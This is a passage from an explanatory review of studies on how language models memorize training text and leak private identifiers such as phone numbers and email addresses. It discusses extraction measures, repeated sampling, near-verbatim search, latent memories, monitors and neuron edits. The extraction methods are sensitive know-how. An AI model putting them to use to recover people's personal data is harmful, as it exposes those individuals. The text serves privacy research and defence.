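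Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained an on/off switch for each attention head, aiming to turn off as many heads as possible without making the model worse at predicting text from WikiText-103, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles. In GPT-2-XL, this turned off 729 of 1,200 heads. The number of sequences the model could extend correctly by 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473, while its perplexity on the benchmark improved from 10.08 to 9.16. With 374 of its 1,024 heads turned off, Pythia-6.9B could reproduce 3,500 of 20,000 sequences.

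Using a second benchmark, LAMBADA, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed a different and smaller set of attention heads. Pythia-6.9B lost 244 heads and could then reproduce 7,222 sequences. Because removing either set reduced recall, they conclude that memorization involves much of the attention mechanism instead of a few critical heads. But they don't report how far the two sets overlap, and a few critical heads could be in both.

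Removing 374 randomly chosen heads from Pythia-6.9B cut recall by a similar amount, to 4,751 sequences, but raised perplexity from 6.90 to 17.20. Exact recall therefore seems to fail after almost any large removal of heads. Choosing the heads carefully keeps the model good at predicting text, at least on the benchmark that guided the choice. Its performance on other text may have suffered.

The drop in exact matches also overstates how much memorized information the model lost. In Pythia-2.8B, the average gap between the two highest token scores on memorized sequences fell from 8.79 to 3.60 after pruning, but the gap on other text was only 1.86. The pruned model was still unusually confident on memorized sequences, so it had probably kept some information about them and made just enough errors to fail the exact-match test.

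*Guess or Recall?* offers a reason why some studies point to the lower layers and others to the upper ones. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier trained image classifiers to recognize different kinds of extractable text from the attention patterns of Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. The classifiers worked best with three categories: guessed text, where the continuation repeats a pattern or overlaps heavily with the prompt; recalled text, which is extractable without such help; and text that is not extractable. On a combined measure of false positives and misses, the lowest score for any category was 89.0%, compared with 64.7% for an older scheme that also takes the number of copies into account.

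The most informative attention for guessed text was in the lower layers and linked repeated pieces in the prompt and the continuation, while for recalled text it was in the top layers, where each position attends to the few tokens before it, much as "much" depends on "thank" and "very" in "thank you very much". The researchers found that 54% of the passages in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset are code, which is often repetitive. They suspect that the low-layer head matters mainly for guessed text and that the finding won't generalize to other memorized passages.

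Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and repetitive text and still found one head in the first layer that was essential for recall, so code can't be the whole explanation. Their models had at most 1 billion parameters and were all smaller than the ones in *Guess or Recall?*, so the role of the lower layers may change with size. The classifiers show only which attention patterns distinguish the categories, and a model might not rely on those patterns to produce the text. Disabling the same heads in small and large models, and measuring the effect on guessed and recalled passages separately, would test whether it does.

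## What follows for the recall of private information?

Many of the words in a licence or a novel can be predicted from the few words before them, so a word like "much" after "thank you very" hardly depends on the trigger. But the first six digits of a phone number barely help predict the seventh, so a model has to get each digit from its weights or its prompt. Hartmann and colleagues think a model is unlikely to invent a correct personal identifier or work one out by reasoning.

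Names, postal addresses and email addresses are less random, but they are also short phrases of several tokens. Someone who sees such information in a model's output can usually misuse it only if every token is correct. For example, a phone number with one wrong digit is either someone else's or not in use.

### Parts of a string and the whole string

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, North American phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile and checked each by hand. They gave Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and had them continue by greedy decoding. Pythia-6.9B reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and even the 160-million-parameter model reproduced 2.7%.

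The table shows the results for Pythia-6.9B. The number of items of each type follows from the published percentages.

| Type | Items | Whole item correct | Parts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 214 | 19.6% | username 26.2%, domain 30.8% |
| IP address | 127 | 14.2% | first to last group: 32.3%, 31.5%, 24.4%, 19.7% |
| Phone number | 61 | 3.3% | area code 19.7%, rest 3.3% |
| Phone number with +1 | 81 | 4.9% | – |

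For phone numbers without the country code, the model got the area code right 12 times but the whole number only twice. An area code is easy to guess if the preceding text names a city. Subramani and colleagues still count it as a risk, because it can reveal roughly where a person lives, as can the last few characters of an email address. But the complete number is a much greater risk, and a measure that counts individual correct tokens hardly distinguishes the two.

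Their similarity score has the same problem. It counts the single-character edits needed to correct the model's output:

score = 1 − (edits / length of the item)

Two random ten-digit numbers agree in one position on average, so chance alone gives an average score of at least 0.1. A number with one wrong digit scores 0.9, but 90 numbers differ from it in exactly one digit, and only one of them is the real number.

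Recall of email addresses rose clearly with model size, from 2.3% in the smallest model to 19.6% in the largest. Recall of phone numbers showed no such trend, but with 61 numbers, each accounting for 1.6 percentage points, the sample is too small to rule one out.

A method's success rate on individual tokens is a misleading measure of how well it recovers whole strings from hidden states. If a method recovered each token of a ten-token string half the time, and its errors were independent, it would recover the whole string about once in 1,000 attempts.

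### Repeated sampling

Greedy decoding gives one continuation per prompt. In ordinary use, programs often sample instead, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a string has probability p after a given prompt, it is missing from one sample with probability 1 − p and from all of n independent samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It therefore appears at least once with probability

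1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a private string has twelve tokens. When the earlier tokens are correct, the model gives eleven of them a probability of 0.8 each. It gives the remaining token only 0.3, less than it gives a rival token. Then:

- The string has a probability of 0.8¹¹ × 0.3 ≈ 0.026.
- Greedy decoding never produces it, because it always takes the rival.
- Fifty samples contain it at least once with a probability of about 0.73.
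- With 115 samples, the probability is about 0.95.

A greedy test would classify this string as safe, but someone who sampled 50 answers would probably see it. Most of the other answers would contain wrong strings, so they might not know which one was real. The formula also holds only if the prompt and sampling settings stay the same, since changing either changes p.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. After one passage of the novel, Llama 1 13B has a probability of 0.143 of writing the next 50 tokens exactly. Greedy decoding misses them because a slightly different version is more likely, with a probability of 0.148.

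### Near-verbatim extraction

Near-verbatim extraction counts a slightly different version of the original text as a success, whereas an exact-match test counts it as a failure. The near-verbatim measure adds up the probabilities of all continuations within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original.

Nobody can check every such continuation, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token passage in at most two places. Sampling can estimate their total probability, but a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples per passage when that probability is near 0.001.

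The researchers instead build continuations one token at a time, keeping the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. They then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of close versions, because the search may have dropped some. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound is 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

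They also tested Pythia models on 10,000 passages from the Pile's Enron emails, the internal correspondence of a collapsed energy company. In the table's last column, a passage counts as extractable if the model's probability of writing the passage's next 50 tokens exactly is at least 0.001.

| Model | Exact, greedy decoding (%) | Exact, probability of at least 0.001 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.74 | 1.92 |
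| Pythia-2.8B | 1.81 | 3.53 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.86 | 5.16 |
| Pythia-12B | 3.84 | 6.52 |

Counting near-verbatim matches raised the rate for Pythia-12B to at least 7.80%. None of 2,000 emails from a collection outside the training data counted as extractable by any of these measures. Greedy decoding missed about 60% of the extractable passages in the smallest model and about 40% in the largest. In the median extractable passage, the exact text's share of the near-verbatim probability rose with model size, from 5% in Pythia-1B to 62% in Pythia-12B.

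These rates are for passages of email, most of which is not private. The Enron collection also contains many duplicates, which the Pile kept, so emails that occur only once may be harder to extract.

For private data, near-verbatim matching can produce both false positives and false negatives. A model's output may have the wrong phone number and still be within five edits of the passage. Or it may have the right number but differ too much elsewhere to count as a match. A better measure would add up the probability of every output that contains the private string, regardless of the surrounding text.

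### Memory or a good guess?

An email address often combines a person's name with an employer's domain, and the prompt may already contain both. The argument that models can't guess identifiers is therefore much weaker for email addresses than for phone numbers. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of an item the prompt gives away:

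cue = length of the longest string shared by prompt and item / length of the item

If the prompt contains a fax number that differs from the phone number only in its last digit, the two share nine of ten digits, and the cue is 0.9. (Luo and colleagues adapt the formula to each type of item.)

The study tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, using the 100 tokens before each item as the prompt. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. For email addresses, the average cue was 0.90 when the model was right and 0.50 when it was wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18.

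The success rate was close to zero for email addresses with a cue below 0.5. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only one or two digits. Prompts that used a person's name but not the original text recovered at most 0.06% of the email addresses and less than 0.01% of the phone numbers.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated how much personal data models memorize. The phone numbers are good evidence for this, at least in these models. The email addresses are weaker evidence, because a model may have memorized an address that it could also have guessed. To find out, researchers would have to compare addresses from the training data with equally guessable ones outside it. The success rates with the original text come from greedy decoding, which would miss the string in the invented example.

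Subramani and colleagues found a far higher rate for email addresses, 19.6%, but in a different model trained on different text. They did not control for cues, so some of their matches may be guesses.

Cooper and colleagues use their comparison of older and newer Wikipedia passages to set a threshold for memorization. They count a training sequence as memorized only if the model assigns it a higher probability than almost all of the newer passages. The threshold was 0.95 for a 10-token continuation and 0.0000089 for a 50-token one. Short strings of ordinary prose therefore require much stronger evidence of memorization.

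A blind guess at a random ten-digit number would be right once in ten billion attempts, so a probability of 0.026 would be clear evidence of memory, provided that the prompt didn't give the number away. The same probability might not be evidence of memory for an email address made up of a name and a company in the prompt. The threshold for such evidence has to come from similar items that the model can't have memorized, such as addresses first published after its training.

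Cooper and colleagues also propose that text should count as extractable only if a realistic number of attempts would produce it. When they tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, the passages that met their threshold for memorization covered 68.5% of the book. But passages with at least a 95% chance of being produced exactly within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

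The smaller figure is more relevant for people who can only query a model, but it may understate the risk from someone who has the weights.

Whether a model recalled a person's address or guessed it affects the remedy, because deleting a document from the training data prevents recall but not guessing, though the difference may not matter to that person. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) also separate the recall of training records from the inference of facts such as a person's age or occupation. Because a model can invent plausible email addresses and phone numbers, their extraction tests separate strings that only look like these from strings they can find in the training data. They found that extraction increased with model size and with how often the data repeats an item.

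Most of these measurements concern contact details. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) tests whether prompts in a different language from the original document can recover email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles. It cautions against applying its leakage rates to more sensitive information, such as government identity numbers or health and financial data, without testing that information separately.

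### Strings that disappear and come back

A string that a model does not output now may appear after a small change to its weights. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked sequences that Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, another open model, had seen early in training. They chose sequences that occurred only once and were hard to compress, which excludes repetitive text. At a series of checkpoints, they gave each model 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the original next 64 tokens.

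The number of edits fluctuated without an overall trend. A model could appear to forget a sequence and later reproduce it more accurately, without having seen it again. Adding random noise to the weights also recovered some missing sequences. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization. They suggest that further training acts like random noise on these sequences, changing the output but leaving the memory in place.

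The invented string shows how this could happen. Suppose that at the difficult position, the rival token has a probability of 0.35 and the correct token 0.30. A slight change in the weights then lowers the rival to 0.31 and raises the correct token to 0.34. Greedy decoding now produces the whole string every time, although the string's probability has risen only from 0.026 to 0.029. From a greedy test, it would seem that a memory had suddenly returned, when very little had changed.

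Duan and colleagues propose a test for latent memories based on the model's cross-entropy loss. In the example, the loss is about 0.30 per token before the change and 0.29 after it (using natural logarithms). The test could therefore flag the string even when greedy decoding missed it.

It is less certain that the models saw these sequences only once. Duan and colleagues excluded sequences that shared 30 or more consecutive tokens with other training text, but shorter overlaps and reworded copies could remain. Two of their published examples are a website's disclaimer and an automatic reply from a chat channel for Ubuntu users. Both probably exist in many versions, and Huang and colleagues found that text of this kind accounted for most apparent memorization from a single exposure. Near-duplicates might explain why a sequence came back during training, but they can't explain why it came back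 after random noise, when the model had received no new text.

A privacy test applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Fine-tuning the model for a new task could make it produce a string that the original never produced by greedy decoding.

### Could one hidden state give a warning?

A monitor could in principle read a model's hidden states as the model writes and stop it before a private string appears, without needing to recover the string. It could give a warning if the state before a phone number identified a person and indicated that the model was about to write that person's number from memory. *Future Lens* suggests that a state often contains some information about the second upcoming token, but it doesn't show that a state would contain this particular information.

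The monitor would have to distinguish memorized numbers from invented ones. A model writing a short story may be about to give a character a phone number, and its hidden state probably encodes that a number comes next. Blocking these invented numbers would make the model less useful without protecting anyone. The model may be more confident when it produces a memorized number, but the output probabilities already show this.

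Haviv and colleagues' idiom experiment suggests that looking inside the model could add little, because their classifier did nearly as well with only the final probability as with the probabilities from every layer. A method that reads the full hidden states might do better, but it should have to beat a monitor that uses only the output.

Private strings are also rare in ordinary use, so even an accurate monitor could produce mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a private string begins at 1 in 100,000 token positions, and the monitor detects 90% of them but also raises an alarm at 1% of all other positions. In 10 million tokens, it would detect 90 private strings and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real. Adding a simple check for digits or an "@" sign would remove many of the false alarms, but not those raised by numbers the model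 made up.

The monitor would also miss some strings. Patchscopes produced much poorer descriptions of rare subjects than of popular ones, and most private individuals are rare subjects. In the twelve-token example, the state just before the difficult token may mostly encode the rival, because the model assigns the rival a higher probability. If sampling then happens to select the correct token, the monitor could have had little warning, and the model may already have written most of the string.

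A simpler defence is to hold back the text until the string is complete and then check it. Hartmann and colleagues note that filtering outputs can be effective when people have no access to the model's weights. But a filter can't tell a real phone number from an invented one by its format, and checking the number against a list of real ones requires somebody to keep such a list.

A hidden-state monitor could also put private information at risk. A large probe trained on real private strings might memorize them. Any hidden states the monitor saved would be sensitive too, since researchers have recovered input text from such states.

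Pal and colleagues tested general text, while Subramani and Luo and their colleagues studied outputs and probabilities. Their results don't show how often one hidden state encodes a private string or how many false alarms a reader of that state would raise. Researchers could test this safely by planting invented phone numbers in a model's training data. They would train a reader on some of the numbers, then test it on the others and on similar numbers the model had never seen. The prompts should include reworded versions, and the researchers should report how many strings the reader catches at a fixed false-alarm rate.

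### Could an edit remove the string?

If a model relied on a few neurons to recall a phone number, a developer could change or switch off those neurons and keep the rest of the model. Luo and colleagues object that studies of such edits, by Venditti and colleagues (2024) and Ruzzetti and colleagues (2025), start from items a model has leaked without checking whether it memorized them. If the model had guessed an email address from a name, there might be no stored address to delete. The edit might instead weaken a general ability to combine names and domains, which the model also uses for harmless tasks.

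Reworded prompts are a problem even for text that a model has memorized. By shifting the prompt, Huang and colleagues could still recover an average of 14 tokens of a passage after neuron pruning. A fragment that short could still contain an entire phone number.

Greedy decoding can also make an edit look more successful than it is. If an edit reduces the probability of the invented string from 0.026 to 0.0026, the chance that the string appears at least once in 50 samples falls from 73% to 12%, but with 500 samples the chance is again above 70%. Greedy decoding would show no difference, since it never produced the string even before the edit.

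A test of such an edit should therefore measure the string's probability across many prompts and repeat the measurement after further training. It should also check for side effects on other people's data and on unrelated tasks.

Subramani and colleagues recommend filtering and anonymizing personal information before training, so that the model can't memorize it. This requires finding the information first. They developed improved detectors and estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses. Their detector for phone numbers without a country code flagged about 1.28 million strings, of which they estimate that only 278,000 were phone numbers. One false positive is 2147483647, the largest value of a common integer type in programming, which starts with a Dallas area code. Deleting everything the detector flagged would remove about a million strings that are not phone numbers.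 It might also leave real phone numbers behind, but the researchers did not measure how many the detector missed.
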